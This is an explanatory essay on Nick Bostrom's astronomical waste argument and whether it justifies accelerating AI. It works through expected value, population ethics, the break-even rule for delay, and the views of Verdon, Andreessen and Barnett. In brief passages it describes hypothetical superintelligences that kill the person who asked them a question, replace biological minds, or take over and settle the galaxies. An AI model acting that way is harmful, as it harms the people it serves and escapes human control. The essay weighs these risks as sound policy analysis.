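# Astronomical waste and whether it supports accelerating AI development

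## The question and the ideas it rests on

Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of space, such as the energy of stars, go unused. On some ethical views, each year before humanity spreads beyond Earth is a loss of good lives that people could have led. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper in the journal *Utilitas*.

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most cautious count. He still concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, by which he means the probability that colonization happens at all, and should accept a long delay if it improves that probability. He therefore rejects an inference his estimate seems to support, that utilitarians should care about speeding up technology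 more than about almost anything else. Bostrom was writing about technology in general, but most people who return to the paper now have AI in mind and want to know whether the argument as a whole gives anyone a reason to build it faster.

### The concepts behind the argument

Nobody knows whether humanity will ever settle other galaxies, so the argument depends on a way to value uncertain outcomes. The usual way is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the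 walker should take the umbrella.

Suppose the walker in the same example minds a soaking a little less, so that getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry with free hands 8. The order of the outcomes hasn't changed, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4, because expected value depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Two people can therefore agree that settling the galaxies soon is better than settling them late, and that settling them late is better than extinction, and still disagree about which risks are worth taking.

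The values in Bostrom's main argument come from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, writes this sum as the number of people times their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both score 1,000, so the total view ranks them as equally good. The formula doesn't include when or where people live, or whether they would have existed regardless of what we did. A happy person orbiting a distant star ten thousand years from now adds as much as an equally happy person in Lisbon today, so an empty solar system counts as a loss.

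The view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with wonderful ones. Some philosophers accept this, and others reject the view because of it. Bostrom thought his estimate of the loss would hold under many other theories. A theory could value friendship, noble character or beauty over pleasure and still count the loss as enormous, provided it adds up value across people and doesn't count a life for much less because it comes later.

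Person-affecting views differ from the total view on whether adding happy people makes an outcome better. On these views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and creating a happy person is not in itself a reason to act. *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". For example, the happiness a couple expects their child to have would not give them a reason to conceive.

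In principle, a person-affecting view covers people who exist now and people who will exist whatever we do. In practice, the second group is nearly empty, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. Any policy big enough to alter the future will alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so different policies lead to different people. Hardly any future person would exist under both of two such policies, so hardly any would be better off under one than the other. That leaves the people alive today, though Bostrom makes an exception for embryos and fetuses, which may become people whose lives our choices affect. On this view, extinction is a disaster because it cuts short existing lives, and a colony founded in ten thousand years matters only if someone alive today lives to enjoy it.

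Bostrom uses "safety" to mean low existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A virus that killed everyone would meet this definition, but a world war fought with conventional weapons, though horrible, would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

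Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction, two of which bear directly on AI. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most capable technology that physics allows. His examples include a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. A ban that never ended would therefore be an existential catastrophe, while a slowdown would only be a delay. Bostrom remarks that even several million years would be "brief" on the relevant scale.

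The other is flawed realization, in which the technology arrives but humanity, or whatever follows it, uses it badly. Bostrom imagines unconscious machine intelligence replacing biological intelligence, leaving an immensely rich civilization with nobody to benefit from it. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, in whatever form, so he does not treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as a loss by definition. Whether a civilization of machines would count as humanity's success or failure therefore depends on what the machines are like and what one values.

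The remaining idea, the "affectable universe", comes from physics. The universe is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating, so the gap between us and a sufficiently distant galaxy grows too fast for even light to cross. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) defines the affectable universe as everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Telescopes can pick up light from the distant past of a galaxy that is now 20 billion light years away, for example, but no ship that leaves today will ever arrive there. The number of galaxies within the sphere falls over time, so waiting puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, in addition to wasting starlight in the rest. Bostrom's 2003 estimates cover a much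 smaller region, the Virgo Supercluster, which is the cluster of galaxy clusters that includes our own galaxy and was big enough to make his point.

### Why the argument became one about AI

*Astronomical Waste* is about the pace of technological development as a whole, though it mentions molecular nanotechnology, life extension and a possible "technological singularity". Economic growth also matters, since a richer society can do more research. The discussion has since focused on AI because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, would affect the development of every other technology.

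In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom called superintelligence "the most important invention ever made" because it would take over the work of inventing. A machine that does research better and faster than people would bring explosive progress in every scientific field at once. In an interview with the businessman Vikas Shah, he described the result as a "telescoping of the future", in which technologies that once seemed millennia away would arrive soon after the machines that design them.

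Space colonization is one of those technologies. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds, and sends them on to further stars. Bostrom presumes that a technologically mature civilization could do this on a large scale. If superintelligence is the quickest way to such a civilization, then when people build it largely determines when colonization starts. That is an assumption, and delaying AI by a year would not necessarily delay everything after it by exactly a year.

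Longer life is another reason to want superintelligence sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. If he is right, the arrival date matters to someone who is now seventy, and to anyone with a person-affecting view, even if they don't care about distant galaxies.

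Superintelligence could also cause human extinction. Bostrom's 2002 list of possible extinctions already included a "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. By 2026 he was also stressing that a superintelligence that shares human aims could help to avert wars and counter new bioweapons.

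Few technologies combine these roles. Better rockets would bring colonization nearer without adding much to the risk of extinction, while an engineered virus could threaten extinction but wouldn't speed up colonization. Speeding up or slowing down superintelligence would change both how much is lost to delay and the risk of catastrophe, and Bostrom's argument is about how to weigh those two things.

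The pace of AI is also politically contested in 2026. Bostrom opens *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with calls for a pause or a permanent halt, including the global ban on advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Accelerationists, by contrast, think AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it. They include some influential technology leaders, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

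### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom's paper is subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and the waste it describes is what humanity loses by colonizing space later than it could have. Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean what humanity would lose by never colonizing space. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes this shift and gives examples, including Siebe Rozendal's statement that extinction "would be an 'astronomical waste'".

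The two losses have different units. The cost of delay is a rate, so many lives per second or per century, and it stops growing on the day that colonization begins. The cost of never colonizing is a total. A landlord with an empty building loses a month's rent for every month it stands empty, and loses the building if it burns down. Both figures depend on how desirable the building is, so anyone who has worked out one of them is well on the way to the other, and I suspect

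 that this is how the phrase drifted.

Bostrom's use of his own figures changed in the same way. The 2003 paper gives its results per second and per century of delay. His 2013 paper cites it for a total, at least 10^54 years of subjective life in a future of software minds, and uses that total to show how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. A year later Nick Beckstead, writing for the Global Priorities Project, set out what he called the standard version of the astronomical waste argument. Its six steps, none of which mentions delay, go from the enormous expected size of humanity's future to the conclusion that the best action depends mainly on its effect on existential risk.

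This matters because the two losses don't always support the same policy. For example, LessWrong's *Astronomical waste*, a short entry on another discussion site, introduces the term for the opportunities humanity is losing "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean *not yet* or *not ever*. It then reports that on many moral theories astronomical waste outweighs every other consideration. That claim supports haste under the first meaning and caution under the second. The entry later separates the two, but a reader who remembers only that claim could cite it for either policy.

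Rebuttals go wrong in the same way. Showing that a year's delay loses only a tiny part of the reachable universe doesn't establish how bad extinction would be, and showing that extinction would forfeit 10^54 years of life doesn't establish that a year's delay does much harm. Someone who objects that slowing AI would be an astronomical waste may be thinking of a ten-year pause, which is a delay, or of a permanent ban, which would mean losing everything.

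*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes the loss that accelerationists describe, access to a new galaxy for every year of delay, from the loss of the cosmos if humanity goes extinct. The EA Forum entry suggests calling the loss from delay "astronomical waste" and the loss from a failed or flawed expansion "astronomical stakes". From here on, this report uses "astronomical waste" only in Bostrom's original sense, the loss from delay, and calls the other loss the loss from existential catastrophe.

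## Bostrom's 2003 argument, step by step

*Astronomical Waste* is only seven pages long. Bostrom begins with the cost of waiting and turns to safety only partway through.

### Counting the lost lives

The paper begins with an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) put the loss in our supercluster at 10^46 or more potential lives for every century of delay. Ćirković worked from the rate at which entropy increases, which is roughly the rate at which usable energy becomes unusable. Turning all of that energy into lives would take a perfectly efficient civilization, and no known technology comes close. Bostrom wanted a figure he could defend as a minimum, so he calculated his own from technologies that someone had at least worked out on paper.

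The Virgo Supercluster has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make them convincing would add little to the bill. The rest is arithmetic:

10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second

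10^55 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per mind = 10^38 minds

So 10^38 simulated people could be alive at once. If each lives for about a century (Bostrom leaves this step unstated), every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century contains about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

The least certain input is the figure of 10^42 operations per second for each star. It comes from Robert Bradbury, who proposed the Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells around a star that capture its light with solar panels and use the energy to run a computer. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Matrioshka Brain* that one could deliver 9 × 10^18 times the power of the Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer, though building it would take more resources than anyone now has. The TaihuLight ran at about 10^17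 operations per second, roughly what Bostrom allows for a single human brain. By their estimate, a star would therefore supply about 10^36 operations per second, a millionth of Bradbury's figure, which would reduce the loss to 10^32 lives per century.

Readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person can use Bostrom's other count, which includes only biological humans. He supposes that an average star could support 10^10 of them, slightly more than Earth's present population. That gives 10^23 people alive at once across the supercluster, and a loss of more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives for each second of delay. Including more of the universe would have made both figures larger, but he stopped at the supercluster partly because a larger region is more likely to contain parts that another civilization will have settled before we could reach them.

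*The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, puts the number of humans who have ever lived at around 10^11. One second of delay loses a hundred times that many lives on the biological count and a billion billion times that many on the simulated count.

The estimates range from 10^23 to 10^46 lives per century, a spread that would discredit most calculations. Bostrom accepts it because his argument needs only "the fact that they are huge". A better reason is that the number of lives doesn't affect his final comparison.

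### The case for haste

If an inventor's work brings colonization forward by one second, then on the cautious count more than ten trillion people will live who otherwise never would. It would take a million vaccination campaigns, each saving ten million lives, to match that. Anything that speeds up technology contributes to this kind of gain, so for a total utilitarian, hardly any other good deed seems to do nearly as much good.

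This conclusion holds only if the future lives are worth living and value adds up across people, without much of a discount for later lives. Bostrom calls the first assumption weak, because most people think that even present lives are usually worth living, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably give its members at least a tolerable existence.

Bostrom allows for value that isn't a simple sum of wellbeing, and for some discounting of the future. Someone might value both total wellbeing and cultural variety, and think the millionth culture adds less than the tenth. As the population grows, the value from variety levels off while the value from wellbeing keeps rising, so the loss from delay stays enormous as long as wellbeing carries significant weight. A small pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later, doesn't remove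 the loss either. If a life lost 1% of its weight for every year before it began, a life starting a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 as much as a life today, and 10^29 such lives would still outweigh 10^24 lives today.

Utilitarians usually reject such discounting. In a footnote, Bostrom concedes that they may have to compromise on this if our actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

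### The reversal

Bostrom writes that all this seems to call for "the greatest possible urgency", but he draws a different lesson because the case for haste leaves out the chance of failure. Anyone who wants to maximize the expected number of good lives has to care about whether colonization happens as well as when.

Bostrom weighs delay against extinction by comparing timescales. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. A delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

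The paper doesn't include the calculation behind that figure, but it's easy to reconstruct. Suppose a colonized supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the probability of this future by one percentage point is worth 1% of its total value, or ten million years' worth. A ten-million-year delay would therefore lose about as much value as the extra percentage point gains.

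The reconstruction also needs the future to have a fixed end. If a delay in growth pushed the end back equally, no time would be lost. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord says that Bostrom had a fixed end in mind: our actions affect when humanity reaches its full size, but not when the stars wind down.

Ord also covers the years of growth before civilization reaches its full size. A year's delay removes a year at the height of civilization, which is worth more than an average year if growth was slow. The difference is small as long as humanity spends most of its time on a high plateau. It would change the comparison only if the future had a very high and narrow peak.

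### The break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a delay of any length. Let p be the chance that humanity survives and colonizes space if it doesn't wait, and p′ the chance if it waits d years. Let T be the number of years the future would last, and v the value it would produce each year. Then:

Expected value without the delay = p × v × T

Expected value with the delay = p′ × v × (T − d)

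The delay pays when the lower line is greater than the upper one, which rearranges to:

(p′ − p) / p′ > d / T

When the change in probability is small, dividing it by p′ gives almost the same result as dividing it by p. So a short delay is worthwhile when the proportional rise in the chance of survival exceeds d/T, the share of the future that the delay uses up.

The length of delay an intervention justifies depends on the proportional increase in the chance of survival. In Ord's example, an intervention raises that chance from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, a rise of 1.25%. With a billion-year future, this would justify a delay of about 12.3 million years. Going from 10% to 11% would justify about 91 million. A one-point gain justifies a longer delay when the odds are poor because delay loses value only if humanity survives. For a one-point gain,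 the justified delay never falls below ten million years, since the chance of survival can't exceed 100%, so Bostrom's "over 10 million" holds whatever the starting odds.

Ord explains why such comparisons use percentages. Years and percentage points of probability have different units, so they can't be compared directly, but a share of the future's length and a proportional change in probability are both numbers without units.

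The rule gives an annual loss rate, which is the share of the future's value lost with each year of delay. On Bostrom's timescale, this rate is one billionth. To make up for the delay, a ten-year pause would need to improve humanity's odds by more than one part in a hundred million, for example from 80% to just over 80.0000008%.

Bostrom puts the conclusion more strongly than this. He writes that even "the slightest effect" on the probability of colonization will outweigh an effect on its timing, that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and that the whole utilitarian program simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" Taken literally, these claims are too strong, because an effect on survival smaller than one part in a billion for each year of delay would matter less than the effect on timing. Waiting 900 million years to raise the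 chance of survival from 80% to 81% would lose far more value than it gained, and a permanent ban would fail the test however safe it made us, because d would equal T. The maxim works as shorthand for the claim that a very small gain in the chance of survival justifies a long delay, and it rarely misleads for delays of years or decades.

The value per year, v, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. On the simulated count, a billion-year future contains 10^45 lives, so one percentage point of extinction risk and ten million years of delay each amount to 10^43 lives. On the biological count, the future contains 10^30 lives, and both amount to 10^28. If astronomers found that the supercluster had ten times as many stars as Bostrom thought, delay and extinction would both be ten times worse, and the break-even point would not change.

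This is why the figure of ten trillion lives a second can't settle whether to prioritize speed or safety. That choice depends only on the length of the future and the change in the odds. The figure matters when comparing either speed or safety with causes such as the vaccination campaign.

Those odds have to include other catastrophes that might happen during the wait, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The background risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year from causes other than the launch of superintelligence. Even a background risk of one in a hundred thousand per year would mean an expected loss ten thousand times as large as Bostrom's annual loss of starlight. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore balances the risk of launching against the background risk. In that model, the best time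 to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety equals the background risk.

### What the reversal takes for granted

The rule follows from expected value by algebra alone. Using it to argue for slowing down also requires assuming that delay lowers the risk, that the future will be long once the danger has passed, that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and that future people matter as much as present people.

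**Delay lowers the risk.** Bostrom doesn't argue for this step in his 2003 paper. He compares the value of time with the value of safety, but doesn't show that delay would make us safer. In a later summary, he writes only that long delays "can theoretically be impersonally optimal if they lower existential risk", where "impersonally" means from a standpoint that counts everyone who might ever live. If faster progress made survival more likely, the same rule would favor speed by the same enormous margin. Ord mentions defensive technologies and collective wisdom as kinds of progress that might reduce existential risk. Putting safety first is therefore not the same policy as going slowly, though people often confuse the two.

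The claim that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival justifies ten million years of delay depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now and will later fall to almost nothing. If humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence but then faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year for good, it could expect to last about a thousand more years, and the same increase would justify only ten years of delay.

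The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that hypothesis. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper, he thinks the best argument for it is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies first accept more danger in order to grow, then spend heavily on safety once they are rich. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas the most worrying real dangers plausibly come from new technology. He also finds it unclear whether more labor on safety would be enough to reduce the risks.

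On the other side, Ord points out that species such as the nautilus have survived for hundreds of millions of years, so very low levels of risk do occur in nature. I'd put limited weight on the comparison, because nautiluses didn't face risks from technology of their own making. But the reversal holds even if such low risk is unlikely for us. If there were just a 1% chance that risk falls far enough for a billion-year future, the expected length of the future would still be at least ten million years, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 100,000 years. That is much less than Bostrom's figure, but still much longer than any pause anyone has proposed.

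**A catastrophe loses nearly all the value.** The formula assigns zero value to the future after a catastrophe. Ord makes the same simplification and notes that it matters little, because if a tenth of the value remained, preventing the catastrophe would be worth only 10% less. Even if nine tenths remained, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify about a million years of delay.

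A different problem is that an action might change how good the future is without changing whether there is one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, quotes Bostrom's "one, two, three and four" and argues that it would hold only if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In one of its examples, governments can form a world state that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. Following the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" would mean forming the world state, even though the expected value of the future is 0.95 of the full value with it and 0.99 without it.

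This can add to the benefits of delay as well as its drawbacks. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that postponing advanced AI might give humanity more time to deliberate before it makes irreversible decisions about power and values. A pause that did this would improve the future even if it left the odds of survival unchanged, and the improvement would outweigh the annual loss of one in a billion just as easily as better odds of survival would.

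**Future people count fully.** Bostrom gives someone born a hundred million years from now the same weight as someone alive today. The case for haste can survive some discounting, as the 1% example showed, but discounting weakens the reversal much more. At 1% a year, the distant future counts for so little that each year of delay loses about 1% of the total value, ten million times the share Bostrom calculates. He applies the ten-million-year figure only to utilitarians who don't discount and who count possible people. He allows that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, since the people she cares about would be dying of old age during the wait.

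## How accelerationists have used or rejected the argument

Accelerationists rarely cite Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, bases his case on thermodynamics, and the investor Marc Andreessen bases his on deaths that AI could prevent. Matthew Barnett discusses the paper at length to explain why he thinks it doesn't apply to AI. Critics most often attack the view that the vastness of space is itself a reason to rush, but that view is hard to find in what these three men have written or said.

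### Hurrying because the universe is shrinking

On this view, stars are burning unused and galaxies are moving out of reach, so humanity should build superintelligence as soon as possible, even if the risk is high. Most statements of this argument come from its opponents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, attributes to accelerationists the worry that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, and another critic reports having heard the argument but doesn't name anyone who makes it.

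Guillaume Verdon came close to the astronomical waste argument in a December 2023 podcast interview. In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls the upside of AI "unimaginable" and appeals to a "responsibility to the future humans" whom a bigger civilization could support. These are the possible people discussed in Bostrom's paper, and Verdon treats their absence as a loss. But he compares building advanced AI with "a hard cutoff" after which it is never built. His objection to permanent stagnation gives almost no reason to oppose a temporary delay, such as a five-year pause.

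Anyone who wants to accelerate AI because the reachable universe is shrinking accepts Bostrom's premises about value but leaves out his comparison with extinction. If a rushed program brought colonization forward by ten years but raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 11%, the added risk would, on Bostrom's timescale, lose about a million times as much value as the earlier start gained. The argument works only if haste adds almost no risk. Effective accelerationists believe something like this, but for different reasons.

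### Effective accelerationism

Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs the chip company Extropic. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos in May 2022, and that it soon caught the attention of Andreessen and other technology investors. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. In a Twitter discussion recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* recounts that the term reached a wider public around the time OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

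Verdon and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. Living things do this by taking in free energy (energy available to do work, such as sunlight or food) and giving off heat. Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of this process, intelligence as a faster form of it, and capitalism as a form in which firms and states compete for resources while civilization as a whole grows. They conclude that people should help the process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

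The physics they cite includes a result known as the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(entropy produced / k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number, so a process that produces a lot of entropy is practically impossible to reverse. Verdon told Fridman that arrangements of matter which capture more energy and release more heat are "exponentially more likely". The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another. For example, a burning forest releases heat much faster than a living one, but most forests are not burning. Truthdig's critical essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls England's theory highly speculative and objects that Verdon writes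 as if it were settled.

Even if the physics were settled, we could only use it to predict what is likely to happen, and e/acc supporters need to know what is good. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

E/acc also replaces the total utilitarian's measure of value. Verdon wants to judge progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In June 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that capturing free energy is a much better goal than pleasure, since pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive. He thinks a civilization that maximized pleasure might end up with drugs and endless scrolling.

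Measuring value in energy use rather than lives makes little difference to Bostrom's argument, because the value per year cancels out of the break-even rule. Someone who cared only about climbing the Kardashev scale should, like Bostrom's utilitarian, accept a long delay for a small increase in the probability of success.

E/acc changes which outcomes count as failure. Verdon and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a civilization of machines could succeed by their standards even after humanity was gone. They also dismiss Bostrom's fear of an advanced civilization without consciousness, arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They don't explain how consciousness helps a civilization capture energy, and if they are wrong, measuring success in joules wouldn't show that consciousness had been lost. Verdon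 expects humans to survive by augmenting themselves with AI. He told Fridman that customers will select for obedient systems, much as people turned wolves into dogs.

#### The risk from AI and the risk from stopping

E/acc has a reputation for rating the danger of extinction near zero, partly because Verdon gave an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability" in a statement quoted by Truthdig. He was more guarded when Fridman asked him for a number. He said that he had none, because the future is too chaotic for anyone to calculate one, and that people who try are biased toward frightening outcomes. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the chance of disaster, nobody can know that it's close to zero.

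Even a "near zero" chance of catastrophe would be high enough to support Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed. Suppose the chance is one in ten thousand, and ten more years of work would halve it. That reduction of one in twenty thousand is worth five thousand times what a ten-year delay would lose on Bostrom's timescale. To reject the delay on Bostrom's terms, Verdon needs the stronger claim that waiting wouldn't make the future safer or would make it more dangerous.

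Truthdig quotes Verdon as writing that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", and his reasons are largely political. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power between one group and everyone else. As Hsu then laid out the argument, a pause fails if even Singapore keeps building AI, so it requires a world government. That government would decide which AIs anyone may build, and the people in charge of it could control the rest of humanity. Verdon added that such power attracts people who want it, and that a society held back in this way might one day meet an asteroid it lacked the technology to deflect.

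In Bostrom's terms, Verdon is warning of permanent stagnation, which is an existential catastrophe. Someone could fully accept the reversal, put safety before speed, and still oppose a pause because it looked like the bigger threat. That position depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Verdon told Hsu that he could "pretty much guarantee" that parasitic people would capture centralized AI power, although he also thinks the future is too chaotic for forecasts of doom. He defends his forecast by arguing that the fear of tyranny is based on data, since history contains many tyrannies and no AI takeovers.

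The concern about tyranny is fair, but it doesn't show that speeding up AI development protects us from it. Fridman objected that slowing down and speeding up can each concentrate power or spread it. Verdon himself complained to Hsu that the AI company Anthropic was close to creating a single dominant AI, and no pause had brought that about. Asteroid impacts big enough to end civilization are so rare that they give us little reason to avoid a ten-year pause, though they do count against one lasting millions of years.

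Verdon also distrusts caution because he thinks it suppresses variety. He and bayeslord cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a society that lets many firms try many things will outgrow one that plans from the top. Hsu raised the objection that people worried about AI would welcome any amount of variety if they could eliminate the small chance of a terrible result for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can eliminate that chance without also losing great innovations, because those also come from rare and unpredictable events.

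Fisher's theorem describes a population in which the unfit die and others carry on. Markets work the same way, since a hundred startups can fail without harming the next one, but there is no other humanity to carry on after a fatal experiment. Verdon compares caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing. The comparison works for an investor who can lose part of a portfolio, but Bostrom's case for safety concerns the loss of everything. An investor who stakes everything each year, with a 1% chance of ruin, has only a 37% chance of still being solvent after a century, however good the other years are.

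The slogan Verdon gave Hsu, "accelerate or die", also has a meaning unrelated to Bostrom's argument. Verdon says that families, companies and nations that don't embrace technology get "faded out" by those that do. This claim concerns whose descendants will populate the future, whereas a total utilitarian counts the lives in that future regardless of whose they are. Verdon also says that nobody has the power to stop progress. If so, accelerationists have no cosmic loss from delay to prevent, though he thinks people can still cause needless suffering along the way.

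Verdon's policy views are milder than his slogans. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and by June 2026 he accepted that some AI regulation might eventually be right, though he preferred none for now. The New Atlantis also quotes bayeslord as calling reliability engineering "valuable work".

Many people who use the e/acc label may not share its metaphysics. In *what is up with e acc*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology and see a ban on AI as they would see a ban on penicillin. According to this participant, they think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the lives AI would save far outnumber the expected deaths from a rogue AI. The discussion also includes the opposing view that many in e/acc care more about AI as humanity's successor.

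### Andreessen and the cost in lives

The penicillin comparison is close to Andreessen's own argument. He published two essays on the subject in 2023, and Truthdig quotes the central lines of both. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June), he writes that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

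Andreessen keeps the idea that delay has victims, but he is talking about deaths. Bostrom's ten trillion lives per second belong to people who never come into existence, so nobody can murder them. Andreessen's argument does not depend on any view about space or the value of creating people, and it would be just as strong if humanity never left Earth.

Taken alone, the murder charge applies to releasing AI too early as well as to delaying it. If someone who holds back a cure is responsible for the patients who die waiting, then someone who releases a dangerous system too early is responsible for the people it kills. Drug regulators face this choice whenever they decide how long a trial should run, and they don't assume that the shortest trial always saves the most lives. Andreessen can say "any deceleration" only because he has already ruled out the possibility that AI destroys the world,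 which leaves much less harm to weigh against the deaths from delay. He disagrees with Bostrom about the size of the risk, and he could be right about that and still accept that a real risk of extinction would outweigh the benefits of speed.

On Truthdig's more ambitious reading, Andreessen worries about existential risk as much as anyone but thinks it comes from "decels", the people who want to slow technology down. That would bring him close to Verdon. But this is a critic's interpretation, and Andreessen's manifesto lists the idea of existential risk among the enemies of progress.

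### Barnett's answer to the reversal

Barnett, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, challenged the reversal in January 2026. He accepts Bostrom's reasoning in the case of an asteroid. An asteroid that left Earth lifeless would end any chance of intelligent life spreading from here, so deflecting it would protect an enormous future. He argues that AI does not threaten the same loss, because AIs that killed everyone could settle the galaxies themselves, an outcome he calls a catastrophe of replacement.

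Barnett leaves the galaxies out of his calculation and considers only the eight billion people alive today. He weighs the disaster of their possible deaths against the faster medical progress, greater wealth and wider range of products that AI could bring them. How long he would wait depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Under Bostrom's rule, the second delay would do at least a million times more good than harm.

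Barnett's support for acceleration also depends on empirical judgments. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, that delay would hardly reduce the risk because technologies mostly become safer through use, and that nobody can foresee how a policy will affect the world over a billion years. Someone who agreed with him about replacement but put the risk of extinction at 20%, and thought a year's work could halve it, would by his reasoning favor a year's delay.

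Barnett describes the 2003 paper a little loosely. He says Bostrom compares the billions of living people whom faster technology might save with the more than 10^23 people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. But Bostrom's numbers are astronomical on both sides. Counting only biological humans, he estimates that a single year of delay loses about 10^21 lives, over a hundred billion times the present world population. So Barnett leaves out a figure that seems to favor speed, though he has no use for it because he puts little trust in predictions about the far future.

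Barnett also takes the argument to be about risks that would eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. Bostrom defines existential risk more broadly, and his definition could still include a takeover by machines that went on to fill the galaxy.

### Do accelerationists stop reading halfway?

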